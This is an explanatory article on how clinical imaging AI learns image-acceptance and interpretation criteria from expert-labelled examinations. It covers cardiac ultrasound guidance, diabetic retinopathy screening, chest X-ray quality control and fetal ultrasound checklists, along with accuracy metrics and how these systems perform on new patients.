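# How clinical imaging AI learns expert criteria from past examinations, and how it fails on new patients

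## What counts as an acceptable image and a correct reading

Clinical imaging AI is software that analyses medical images, such as ultrasound clips, X-rays and photographs of the retina. Some products help a nurse or technician obtain a usable image, while others check images for disease. Most recent products use neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that turn an image into a score. Developers set those numbers using past patients' examinations that experts have already judged, and hospitals then run the finished software on new patients.

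Experts make two judgements. They use an *acceptance criterion* to decide whether an image is good enough to use, for example because certain structures are visible. They use an *interpretation rule* to turn what they see in the image into a grade, category or diagnosis for the patient. The two are easy to confuse because an experienced doctor may make both within seconds, but either can go wrong independently. A doctor can misread a sharp image, and a bad image may not show what the doctor needs to interpret. Huh and Park (2026) point out in *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI for bedside ultrasound, that if the operator never obtains the right view, neither an expert nor an algorithm can recover what is missing.

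### Is the image usable?

A common standard for accepting ultrasound images is the five-point scale of the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP). ACEP's *Emergency Ultrasound Standard Reporting Guidelines* (2018) assigns grade 1 when the reviewer can recognise no structures and grade 2 when structures are just recognisable but insufficient for a diagnosis. A grade 3 image meets the minimum for diagnosis despite technical or other flaws, and grades 4 and 5 describe good and excellent images of all the structures. The practical cutoff is therefore between grades 2 and 3. On the same form, the reviewer separately records whether the doctor's reading was right, so a scan graded 5 for quality can still count as a missed diagnosis. The reviewer checks the reading against both the images and outside evidence, such as a CT scan or an operative report.

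Developers have adopted that boundary more or less unchanged. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2023), cleared UltraSight AI Guidance, an app that shows non-specialists how to move an ultrasound probe to obtain ten standard views of the heart, each an agreed cross-section that a complete examination must contain. The app displays a quality bar during scanning, on which "high quality" means ACEP grade 3 or more. The FDA's 2020 decision on a similar earlier product, Caption Guidance, is reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance* and includes a warning that only qualified medical professionals may interpret the images. Software of this kind helps users obtain acceptable images and leaves interpretation to a doctor.

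The ACEP scale's obvious weakness is that it names no anatomical structures, so the same five phrases have to serve for a heart, a lung or a pregnancy. *Novel Scoring Scale for Quality Assessment of Lung Ultrasound* (Balderston, Brittan and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a scale that lists what a lung image should contain, such as rib shadows and the line of the pleura. Two reviewers graded 100 lung scans on the ACEP scale, and two others graded the same scans on the lung-specific one. Agreement between reviewers was 0.55 on the ACEP scale and 0.70 on the lung-specific scale, where 1 would be perfect. The study involved only one hospital and four reviewers, but the direction of the difference is what one would expect, since vaguer wording leaves more to the individual grader.

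### What does the image show?

Diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, has a well-known interpretation rule. Clinical trials used a scale with 13 levels, but according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), doctors found the levels and grading rules too hard to remember, and most did not use them. *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003), the consensus of 31 specialists from 16 countries, set out a simpler scale for ordinary practice. It has five stages: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Proliferative usually means that fragile new vessels have grown.

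Wu, Fernandez-Loaiza and colleagues (2013), in *Classification of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, spell the stages out. Mild disease means a few microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls. Severe disease follows the "4:2:1 rule", under which any one of these findings is enough:

- haemorrhages in all four quadrants of the retina
- beaded veins in at least two quadrants
- abnormal small vessels within the retina in at least one quadrant

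In each case the finding must be at least as bad as in a particular standard photograph. Even this very explicit rule depends partly on pictures, because it gives the number of quadrants in words but defines the amount of bleeding only by the photograph.

### One examination, from camera to new patient

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain that uses a separate neural network for each of the two judgements, so an examination can be followed from start to finish.

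Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes had her yearly check in 2017. A nurse photographed each retina, usually twice, once centred on the macula (the area of sharpest vision) and once on the optic disc. Later, people labelling images for the developers gave the macula photograph two labels. They labelled it "gradable" because at least 80% of the back of the eye was visible and a small haemorrhage would have shown up, and "referable" because it showed a haemorrhage and not just microaneurysms. Training then adjusted one network to reproduce the gradability labels and another to reproduce the disease labels, in each case by reducing the loss function, which measures how far the output is from the label. The developers then set a threshold of 0.5 for the "not gradable" score and 0.1 for the "referable" score. The hospital switched the system on in July 2020. Whenever a new patient's macula photograph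 scored above either threshold, the software proposed sending the patient's images to an ophthalmologist. A general practitioner saw the proposal and made the decision.

### Measuring how often the software is right

Any test of such a system needs an answer to hold it against. This is the *reference standard*, which might be a panel's majority vote or a biopsy result. The usual measures are then simple counts. Take an invented example of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease:

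| | Software flags | Software does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Disease absent | 45 | 855 | 900 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients whom the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 90 of 135, or 67%.

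PPV differs from the other two in that it depends heavily on how common the disease is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If only 1% of patients have the disease, the same software's PPV drops from 67% to about 15%, because there are now many more healthy patients who could trigger false alarms for each patient with the disease. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of a Google system after it had screened more than 600,000 people. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. But only 3.7% of the patients had disease that severe, and PPV was 50.7%, meaning that about half of the people flagged as severe were not.

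Those figures cover only gradable photographs, so they depend on which images were accepted as well as how they were interpreted. The ophthalmologists who supplied the reference standard found 13.1% of the 4,537 sampled photographs ungradable for retinopathy, while the software rejected 20.9%. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that the gradability cut-off favoured the accuracy of the subsequent disease model. This choice is defensible because patients with an ungradable eye were sent to a specialist anyway. Still, a strict acceptance criterion can make a reading model appear more accurate by excluding hard images.

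The meaning of "positive" also varies among software that checks image quality. In Navarre it means "not gradable". For Caption Guidance, which can record a clip automatically when it predicts good quality, it means "diagnostic". The Innolitics text cites the "high specificity" of that feature because 97.85% of automatically recorded clips were diagnostic, but by the definitions above that figure is a PPV. It was bound to be high because trained sonographers were holding the probe and most of their clips were good anyway.

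Sensitivity and specificity both change when the threshold moves. The *area under the curve* (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the diseased image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. For UltraSight's quality bar, the FDA summary reports an AUC of 0.86, measured against the labels of three cardiologists. A good AUC does not show that the threshold was well chosen.

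*Kappa* measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give. Say two experts sort 100 images into usable and unusable. They agree on 80 usable and 10 unusable ones, and split the remaining 10 evenly, so that each calls 85 images usable. They agree 90% of the time. But two people who each said "usable" 85% of the time at random would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of the images. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that they cover: (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. In Navarre, kappa between the software's referral proposals and the majority vote of three ophthalmologists was 0.82. Each ophthalmologist, set against the other two, scored between 0.79 and 0.84, which gives an idea of how much experts differ on the same eyes. (The software's own output broke the ties in that second comparison, so it leans slightly in the software's favour.)

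### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the *training set* to adjust the network, and the *validation set* to compare versions of it and choose the threshold. They should not use the *test set* until those choices are final, because results on any images used to make those choices will look better than they should. For gradability, Pinto and colleagues used 8,744 training photographs and 8,592 validation photographs. Their test set was 489 eyes from patients who were in neither of the other sets.

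A test set can be clean in this sense and still be a poor guide to performance on other patients. The gradability network's specificity, the share of usable photographs it passed, was 96% on the validation photographs and 97% on the hospital's own test set. It was only 86% on EyeQ, a public collection, and 62% on OIA-DDR, another public collection with photographs from 147 hospitals and 42 camera models.

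Part of the fall may come from the labels, since other people decided what counted as ungradable in those collections, and nobody built OIA-DDR to test image quality. But that rather strengthens the point. The hospital's test patients shared its cameras, its nurses' habits and its working definition of "gradable" with the training patients, so a test on them could not reveal how far the network depended on any of these. (It could not say much about sensitivity either. Only 15 of the 489 eyes were ungradable, and the estimate of 53% came with a range from 27% to 80%.)

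*External validation* is testing on patients from sites that supplied no training data, and a *distribution shift* is any difference between the training patients or images and the later ones. UltraSight's developers collected their test data at separate sites, but *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that only 6% to 13% of medical imaging AI papers include external validation. It also cites a review in which 81% of studies lost performance on outside data. The loss is often modest. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, almost a quarter of the studies in one such review reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

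### Why the model learns the examples and not the rule

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Google retinopathy system, describes deep learning as a way for an algorithm to program itself from examples, "removing the need to specify rules explicitly". This is the method's great attraction, but it also causes much of the trouble. During training the network receives the pixels of a photograph and its label, but not the 4:2:1 rule. If the label is only "refer" or "do not refer", as in Navarre, it does not show which stage the expert had in mind or which finding decided the matter.

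Many different rules can fit the same labels. Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 photographs labelled by the 4:2:1 rule, but learns a cruder rule that calls the disease severe whenever the total number of haemorrhages is high, wherever they are. If the two rules agree on 990 of the photographs, the network matches 99% of the labels, and only the other ten can train it towards the correct rule. It would also score about 99% on a test set from the same clinic, where the rules would disagree on about the same proportion of cases. The two rules give different answers only for kinds of patients who were rare in the training data, such as someone with heavy bleeding confined to one quadrant.

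The labels may also depart from the written rule. When Pinto and colleagues reviewed a public collection called APTOS, they found photographs labelled "mild" that were "moderate" under the international scale, and they changed 165 labels, 9% of the images they were using. Without these corrections, "do not refer" would have counted as the right answer for those eyes in training.

Experts, by contrast, know what a criterion is for and can adjust it. In Navarre, the software kept the threshold its developers had set, and the share of examinations it classified as ungradable rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, possibly because of the pandemic, but the general practitioners did not refer correspondingly more patients. Pinto and colleagues infer that the doctors had relaxed their standard and were looking for signs of disease in photographs they would once have rejected.

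## Training a model to score whether an image is good enough

The most direct way to teach a network an acceptance criterion is to have experts grade past images by it and then train the network to predict their grades. Nobody has to write code to detect a heart valve or measure the sharpness of an edge, so the method suits a criterion like the ACEP scale, which names no structures for such code to detect.

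Huh and Park judge the evidence for AI guidance to be most mature in heart ultrasound, at least for obtaining a fixed set of standard views. These views are hard for a beginner to find because the operator has to hold the probe against a gap between the ribs and angle it until the beam cuts the heart along the right plane. According to the review *Assisted probe guidance in cardiac ultrasound*, image quality depends on the operator's skill, the machine's settings, and the patient's acoustic properties. A low quality score may therefore result from a nurse holding the probe badly or from a heart that is difficult to image, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

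### From grades to labels

UltraSight's developers reduced the five ACEP grades to two labels, "diagnosable" for grade 3 or more and "non-diagnosable" for the rest. This loses information, because an excellent clip gets the same label as a barely adequate one. Two clips on either side of the border get opposite labels, even though a cardiologist might well swap them on another day. Each clip also has a target view, since a good image of the heart from one angle may be useless as a different standard view.

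According to the FDA, the version it cleared in 2023 was developed using 5 million ultrasound frames from 580 people, or about 8,600 frames per person. Successive frames of the same heart are nearly identical, so the number of people is a better measure of the human variety in the data than the number of frames. If the 580 were a random sample of patients, an anatomical variant found in one person in 1,000 would have only a 44% chance of appearing in the data.

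Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) give a much larger figure in *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, which describes a randomised trial of UltraSight at Stanford University. They put the data behind the software at more than 50,000 heart ultrasound examinations. The two figures cannot describe the same data, because 580 people would have needed about 86 examinations each. The company may have retrained a later version on more data, or the larger figure may include material that it did not count as development data in its submission to the regulator. That submission is the better authority for the version cleared in 2023. The discrepancy matters because Kumar and colleagues cite the larger dataset's size and diversity to support using the software on a broad range of patients.

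### What training makes smaller

According to Kumar and colleagues, the developers began with ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and trained it further on heart ultrasound. For each frame, the network estimates which standard view the frame shows, how the probe would have to move to reach the target view, and how good the image is. Each of these three outputs has its own loss function.

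For the view, the loss is *cross-entropy*. It is easiest to follow with a simple yes/no label such as "usable". If y is the label (1 for usable, 0 for unusable) and p is the network's score, then

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For a usable clip, only the first term counts. A score of 0.8 gives a loss of −ln(0.8), or 0.22, while a score of 0.2 gives 1.61 and a score of 0.01 gives 4.61, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. After each batch of images, training changes the network's adjustable numbers slightly to lower the loss. When there are several possible answers, as with the standard views, the loss is −ln of the probability that the network assigned to the correct one.

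Cross-entropy also determines what such a score means. Suppose experts called 70% of a group of similar-looking clips usable. The average loss over the group is lowest if the network scores every clip 0.7 (a loss of 0.61, against 0.76 for a score of 0.9). The score therefore tends towards the proportion of similar training images that these particular experts accepted. It reflects sharpness, or which structures are visible, only to the extent that these correlated with the experts' labels. If an image resembles nothing in the training data, the network still produces a score, but there is no such proportion for it to approach.

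For the probe's position, the loss is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and correct movements. If the probe should turn 20 degrees and the network predicts 14, the squared error is 36. If it predicts 8, the squared error is 144, so doubling the error quadruples the penalty. This loss also pulls predictions towards the average of the possible answers. If two equally common situations produce the same image, but one requires a 30-degree turn to the left and the other a 30-degree turn to the right, predicting no turn gives the lowest average loss even though it is wrong in both situations.

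For image quality, the developers used *ordinal regression*, a family of methods for labels that have an order but no fixed spacing. Plain cross-entropy over five grades would ignore the order, so that mistaking a grade 4 clip for grade 1 would cost no more than mistaking it for grade 3. One common remedy is to split the grade into four yes/no questions (is it at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, at least 5?) and add up the cross-entropy for each. For a grade 4 clip the correct answers are yes, yes, yes and no:

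| Network's scores for the four questions | Grade they suggest | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.10 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 1 | 6.5 |

Larger errors are now penalized more heavily. Another advantage is that one of the questions the model is trained to answer, whether the clip is at least grade 3, matches exactly the ACEP border between unusable and usable.

Training then reduces a weighted sum of the three losses. Because the three outputs share most of the network, a heavy weight on position may improve the directions but worsen the quality score. UltraSight's loss weights are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how the developers balanced the three. The developers also added altered copies of the training images, some rotated or brightened and others with simulated probe movement. These copies help the model handle a dim screen or an unsteady hand, but they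 do not add the kinds of hearts or chests that were missing from the original data.

### From recorded probe positions to instructions

A nurse can learn from a quality score that the picture is poor, but not how to improve it. To give that guidance, the network needs a different kind of label, which the developers obtained without having experts annotate frames one by one.

The FDA (2025) cleared a newer version of UltraSight in December 2025, and the company's summary, which Innolitics reproduces, explains how the labels for testing the directions were made. A device recorded the probe's position while an operator scanned a patient. The position at which the operator reached the target view became the goal, and the difference between it and the position at any other frame gave the correction for that frame. For example, if the probe was 15 degrees too far clockwise and a centimetre too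 low two seconds before an expert found the view, the label for that earlier frame is "turn 15 degrees anticlockwise, slide up one centimetre". Every frame on the way to the view gets a label this way, which helps to explain how 75 people could yield 2.3 million test frames for the 2023 version.

UltraSight breaks the correction into five cues: rotate, tilt or rock the probe, or slide it in either of two directions across the chest. On the screen, a three-dimensional picture of a probe shows the turns, and a cross shows the slides. Caption Guidance uses a similar approach. According to the text at Innolitics, its developers trained it on clips from trained sonographers and used the probe's ideal position for each view to work out the directions it gives.

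Each patient in the training data has their own recorded goal, so the labels are correct even for a heart that lies a little to one side. A new patient has no recorded goal, so the software must infer the correction from the image alone. This works to the extent that similar images needed similar corrections in past patients.

The operator's skill also matters. Experts quickly get near the right spot, while a beginner may place the probe where an expert wouldn't linger. Huh and Park warn that models trained on experts' images may not work well on novices' scans unless the training data include some scans by novices. An unusual starting position is difficult for the network in much the same way as unusual anatomy.

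The directions for moving the probe were the weakest part of UltraSight in the company's 2023 tests. The FDA reports a mean AUC of 0.821 for yes/no questions such as whether the probe needs to turn clockwise, just above the required 0.8. The low score is less of a concern because the display updates continuously, so an operator who follows a wrong direction will usually see the image get worse. For Caption Guidance, bench tests of the directions were too small to validate every movement statistically, and the FDA also considered the clinical trials.

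### From score to decision

The UltraSight display has three states. In the "no heart" state, no heart tissue is visible and the user has to find some. In "navigate", the heart is visible but the quality indicator shows fewer than 8 bars, so the user follows the movement cues. When the continuous quality score reaches the acceptance threshold of 8 bars, the display changes to "hold position", the tail of the on-screen probe turns green, and the user records a clip by hand.

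Telling these states apart turned out to be easy. Against frame-by-frame labels from expert sonographers, the company measured a mean AUC of 0.988. Whether a cardiologist would call a finished clip diagnosable was harder to predict, with the AUC of 0.86 that the FDA reports for the quality bar. The FDA also gives a PPV of 0.93. (The FDA summary is inconsistent about the size of this test. Its table lists 312 people and 5,800 clips, while the text speaks of 312 clips. The AUC's confidence interval, 0.85 to 0.87, is too narrow for 312 clips, so the table is probably right.)

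The company had to show a PPV above 0.75, but if 80% of the test clips were diagnosable, a bar that turned green at random would also pass, and the summary omits the actual percentage. The 2025 version had to meet a better criterion, a *false positive rate* below 0.2. This rate is the share of non-diagnosable clips that the software accepts, and it does not change with the proportion of diagnosable clips in the test. The limit is still fairly generous, since the software could accept almost a fifth of unusable clips.

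Caption Guidance and HeartFocus, a similar product from the French company DESKi, also have *automatic capture*, which saves a clip as soon as its predicted quality passes the threshold. If no clip passes, the user can ask for the best one so far, which both products find by scoring the images throughout the scan. Innolitics' *Cardiac Guidance*, the record of a January 2025 update to Caption's software, lists the same functions and no new clinical data, so the original trials remain the main evidence for them.

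### Three trials with novices

*Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms* (Narang, Bae and colleagues, 2021) reports the main trial of Caption Guidance. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then scanned 30 patients each, 240 in all, with the software's help. A trained sonographer scanned the same patients on the same type of machine without the software. Five cardiologists then judged whether each examination as a whole was good enough to assess particular features of the heart. If a nurse left early, the company trained a replacement, so the results describe nurses who finished the study.

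The trials of UltraSight and HeartFocus followed almost the same plan, again with 240 patients and five cardiologists. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports the HeartFocus trial, which took place at one hospital in Bordeaux and one in New York. The four main questions in every trial were whether a cardiologist could judge the size and function of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber), the size of the right ventricle, and whether there was fluid around the heart.

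| Share of novices' examinations good enough to assess | Caption Guidance | UltraSight | HeartFocus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four main features | 92.5–98.8% | 93–100% | 100% |
| Aortic valve | 91.7% | 89% | 98.8% |
| Tricuspid valve | 83.3% | 74% | 95.4% |
| Size of the inferior vena cava | 57.5% | 67% | 78.3% |

The main results are very good. In the Caption trial, 98.8% of the nurses' examinations were good enough to judge left ventricular size. But the inferior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood from the lower body to the heart, was hard to image in every trial. Only 57.5% of examinations with Caption Guidance showed it well enough. This table is not a reliable way to rank the products, because the trials used different patients, probes and judges.

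In the HeartFocus trial, the experts obtained an adequate picture of the vein in 98.3% of the same patients, which suggests that it was hard to see in few of them. Most of the shortfall there must therefore come from the nurses and the software together. The expert's scan is also a useful comparison for unusual patients, because without it nobody could tell whether an examination failed because of the patient's anatomy or because of the guidance.

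Whether an image is "good enough" is a matter of opinion, judged by much the same criterion that the developers used for training. For individual clips, the cardiologists in all three trials used the ACEP scale. Huh and Park call expert-rated adequacy a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for what patients care about, and found few studies that measured patients' outcomes. If a clip looks fine to a cardiologist but doesn't show an abnormality the patient has, it counts as a success in both training and the trial.

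The Caption trial provides a partial check on this. For the four main features, the cardiologists' findings from a nurse's examination matched their findings from the sonographer's examination of the same patient in 92.5% to 99.6% of cases. Agreement on the other features was lower, at 83.2% to 95.2%. Separate software that estimates the heart's pumping function also returned a result less often on the nurses' scans than on the sonographers'.

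### What automatic capture accepts and what it leaves behind

In the Caption trial, the software captured 46.2% of the nurses' clips automatically, and the cardiologists rated 93.8% of these as diagnostic. Across all ten views, about 78% of the nurses' clips were diagnostic. If the nurses recorded every view in every patient, only about 65% of the remaining clips would have been diagnostic.

Trost and colleagues give the full breakdown for HeartFocus, whose nurses recorded 2,362 of a planned 2,400 clips:

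| How the clip was saved | Share of clips | Diagnostic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 67.4% | 99.7% |
| Best clip so far | 21.3% | 93.9% |
| By hand | 11.3% | 40.5% |

The three groups are not comparable, so this does not prove that nurses should leave the recording to the software. The software captures a clip automatically when the view is easy to get, leaving the nurse to save the ones that never reached the threshold. The 40.5% reflects those patients and views as much as the nurses' judgement.

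The table also shows that the threshold was strict, because the software did not automatically capture roughly 27% of the diagnostic clips. A lower threshold would have captured more of them, along with more bad clips. DESKi evidently preferred to miss good clips rather than capture bad ones, which makes sense when the user has two other ways to save a clip.

Automatic capture could fail in two ways on a patient with unusual anatomy. It may never trigger, in which case the nurse scans for longer and falls back on clips of lower average quality, though she can at least see that it has failed. It may also trigger on an image that resembles a standard view but isn't one, and the nurse will probably move on because she has no experience of her own with which to question the green light. In the HeartFocus trial, only about five automatically recorded clips fell short of diagnostic quality. That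 is reassuring for patients like those in the trial, but whether it applies to patients with unusual anatomy depends on who was enrolled.

### Which patients the trials included

HeartFocus met its four main goals in every patient, whatever their weight. Trost and colleagues conclude that obesity did not affect the quality of the examination, and they found no significant differences between groups defined by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The more demanding measures leave room for doubt:

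| Share of nurses' scans good enough | BMI under 25 (97 patients) | BMI 25 to under 30 (93 patients) | BMI 30 or more (50 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four main features | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Size of the inferior vena cava | 85.6% | 73.1% | 74.0% |
| Apical two-chamber clip | 86.6% | 82.8% | 74.0% |
| Short-axis clip at the mitral valve | 94.8% | 91.4% | 82.0% |

In eight of the ten standard views, the share of diagnostic clips was lower in obese patients than in those with a BMI under 25. For the short-axis view at the mitral valve, the gap would be statistically significant in an ordinary test comparing just these two groups. One such result among some twenty comparisons could easily be chance, so the data do not prove that the software works less well in obese patients, but they do not support the claim that weight makes no difference either. Because the study included 50 obese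 patients, the true share of diagnostic two-chamber clips in this group could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

A result of 100% in every group also cannot reveal any real difference between the groups. The four main questions require only a rough visual judgement, which a cardiologist can often make from a few good clips out of ten.

Trost and colleagues excluded people with a known anatomical condition that would limit one or more of the views, such as chest deformity or pneumonectomy (the removal of a lung). After a pneumonectomy, the heart can shift into the empty side of the chest, so the usual probe positions no longer apply. The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether nurses can obtain standard views in people who have them, but it means the trial did not test the patients for whom the learned directions are most likely to be wrong. Of 247 people screened, 246 enrolled,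 so at most one was turned away for this reason. Such patients must be rare, or they never reached screening.

About 70% of the 240 patients had a known cardiac abnormality, and 44 had an implanted device. But these were mostly the common conditions of a cardiology department. Only one patient had congenital heart disease, and a good result in one such patient is little guide to results in others. The trial did not include emergency departments or intensive care units, where patients often cannot turn onto their side. DESKi paid for the trial, and several of the investigators work for the company.

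UltraSight's 2025 test data have similar limits. They come from 134 people with BMIs from 18 to 39.3, so none were in the most severe category of obesity, which starts at 40. According to the summary at Innolitics, the company analysed its results by BMI, age and sex, and compared patients from the US and Israel, but the summary gives no figures for these groups. It lists retraining the model for particular demographic groups as a change the company may make later.

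### What a randomised trial adds

None of the three nurse trials had a group of novices who scanned without guidance, so their results cannot separate the software's contribution to the success from that of the course and practice that came with it.

Kumar and colleagues did include an unguided group. They randomly assigned 38 internal medicine residents at Stanford to carry a portable ultrasound device with or without UltraSight for two weeks and use it as they liked on the wards. Afterwards, the residents had to obtain five views of the heart without guidance on a different device, a Butterfly iQ+. They all scanned the same person, known as a standardised patient, so that everyone faced the same task.

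Thirty-three residents completed the final test. Those who had practised with guidance took a median of 151 seconds to obtain the five views, against 267 seconds for the others, and their images scored 15 points out of 25, against 11. Three members of the research team scored the images without knowing which group each resident belonged to. The effect is large given that the residents had used their devices only about five times each. It came mainly from two difficult views. The groups did not differ in speed or quality for the inferior vena cava, the view with the weakest results in the nurse trials.

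Before anyone had used the software, the group assigned to guidance failed to obtain 18 views and the other group only 4. At the end, the numbers were 1 and 8. Kumar and colleagues think the starting gap may be due to chance, and with groups of 19 it may well be, but it makes the improvement harder to interpret.

Randomisation makes it much more plausible that the software caused the difference. Because the residents took the final test without UltraSight, the trial measured what they had learned and retained, not how well the quality bar or the directions work on the patient being scanned. The trial also cannot show how results vary among patients, because it used only one, who had adequate acoustic windows (the gaps between ribs and lung through which ultrasound reaches the heart). Using a single patient was a sensible way to make the residents' times comparable, but testing how well the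 software works on unusual patients would require many different patients and operators of similar skill.

### Quality scores for chest X-rays

Image quality scoring is also used outside ultrasound. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoQC, free software that checks large collections of chest X-rays before developers train other models on them. It combines conventional statistics with neural networks. The team used 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries. They considered the labelling task unambiguous, so a single radiologist in training labelled the images, supervised by a senior colleague.

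Here a positive result means a *poor* image. The quality-scoring step had a specificity of 96.7%, so it seldom rejected a good X-ray, but its sensitivity was only 34.0%, so it let through about two thirds of the poor ones. Selby and colleagues traced the misses to scratches and pixel drop-out (spots where the image data are missing), which were especially common in one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. When they set aside the images with these defects, sensitivity rose to 100% for the remaining poor X-rays, which were blurred, too low in contrast or otherwise poor in ways the software could detect.

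That 100% is less impressive than it looks, since the team reached it by removing the kinds of image on which the software had failed. But the exclusions show that, on a new collection, the software worked on some types of defect and could not detect others, rather than becoming slightly worse at everything. A scratched X-ray received a passing score, with no warning to the user that the score didn't cover scratches.

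## Detecting the anatomy first and then applying the written rule

Unlike the ACEP scale, many acceptance criteria name structures. A standard view of a fetus's brain has to show particular parts of the brain, and a good mammogram has to include some of the muscle behind the breast. When a criterion names structures, developers can train a network to find or measure them and write the criterion itself as a *rule layer*, ordinary program code that uses the network's output to check whether the image passes.

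Experts label the images by outlining a muscle, marking the position of a nipple or recording whether a structure is visible, instead of grading each image as a whole.

Detecting the anatomy first makes a rejection easier to understand. A sonographer learns more from the reason "cerebellum visible" than from a quality score of 0.4, and she can check it on the screen. The criterion is also easier to change. If a screening programme lowers its minimum muscle angle from 15 to 10 degrees, a programmer edits one number, whereas experts would have to regrade the training images for a network that scores quality directly. But the code can use only what the network already measures, so a new rule about skin folds would require experts to label them and a network that detects them.

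The method can also fail in more ways. The network may miss or misplace a structure, the code may express the criterion badly, and the written criterion may omit something experts consider when grading. Better detection can fix only the first of these problems. A network trained on whole-image grades can at least learn the experts' unwritten habits, although nobody can tell from its score which ones it has learned.

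### Sonio Detect and the fetal brain

Sonio Detect, from the French company Sonio, checks fetal ultrasound images during the examination. It identifies the standard view, looks for the structures that belong in it, then goes through a list of criteria, each requiring a structure to be present or absent. The display highlights any unmet criterion in yellow, and the user can overrule it.

The FDA (2024) cleared version 2 in April 2024. The company's summary lists five criteria for the transthalamic view, a slice across the fetal head, in the second and third trimesters:

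- the cavum septum pellucidum (a small fluid-filled space at the front of the brain) or the pillars of the fornix (nerve bundles near it) are visible
- the cavum septum pellucidum is visible
- the Sylvian fissure, a deep groove in the side of the brain, is visible
- the thalami, a pair of structures in the middle of the brain, are visible
- the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is not visible

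The cerebellum belongs to a different standard view, so if it appears here the slice is probably at the wrong angle.

Long checklists often reject good images. If each of five detectors passes a good image 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a good image has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of passing all five. Almost a quarter of good images would therefore get at least one yellow flag. If the rule required only four of the five, 98% of good images would pass, but so would more than 80% of images that lacked one structure. The fetal ultrasound audit in *Quality-improvement program for ultrasound-based fetal anatomy screening using large-scale clinical audit* used a graded score, the number of criteria an image met divided by the maximum, so a head image that met six out of seven scored 0.86. Sonio's summary does not give a rule for combining the five items into one verdict.

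Real detectors are not independent. Any image that meets Sonio's second criterion also meets the first, so the list contains at most four separate checks. Blur may also hide several structures at once, so that the failures fall in fewer images. Still, 77% is a reasonable guess for version 2. Across all its brain structures, the software had a sensitivity of 93.4% and a specificity of 94.9%. To pass a good transthalamic image, it must detect three structures and not falsely detect a cerebellum, and 0.934³ × 0.949 is again 77%.

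The thalami should be visible in the image and the cerebellum should not, so the software flags a good image if it misses the thalami but passes a bad one if it misses the cerebellum.

Version 3 received clearance on 16 March 2026, according to Innolitics' *Sonio Detect (v3)* (2026). It recognises more views and can draw boxes around some structures, but the five transthalamic criteria are the same.

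| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 36,769 | 22,496 |
| Standard views, second and third trimesters | 18 views, sensitivity 93.7% | 40 views, sensitivity 90.1% |
| Brain structures, second and third trimesters | sensitivity 93.4%, specificity 94.9% | sensitivity 94.1%, specificity 95.1% |
| Heart and chest structures, second and third trimesters | sensitivity 91.9%, specificity 97.6% | sensitivity 91.4%, specificity 96.3% |
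| Heart and chest structures, first trimester | sensitivity 86.1%, specificity 93.8% | sensitivity 87.2%, specificity 92.1% |

These are good results for individual structures, but they do not show whether version 3 is better than version 2, because the test images and the lists of structures changed. Detection is harder in the first trimester, when the fetus is much smaller. Version 3 found only 81.5% of visible thalami at that stage, so it would wrongly report them missing in almost one in five images that show them.

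Neither summary gives the rate at which the completed checklist matched an expert's verdict on the whole image, and Sonio did no clinical study for either version. The company says it also checked performance by BMI, ultrasound manufacturer and other groupings, but gives no results. The version 3 summary no longer lists the pillars of the fornix as a detectable structure but keeps the criterion that mentions them, so the first two items may now amount to the same check.

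Morisset, Amabile and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in an abstract in *Poster Session 1*. They tested a version of the software without FDA clearance on 34,001 images from 69 centres. Eighteen expert sonographers supplied the reference standard. The software recognised 90.6% of the second- and third-trimester views.

### One geometric rule for mammograms

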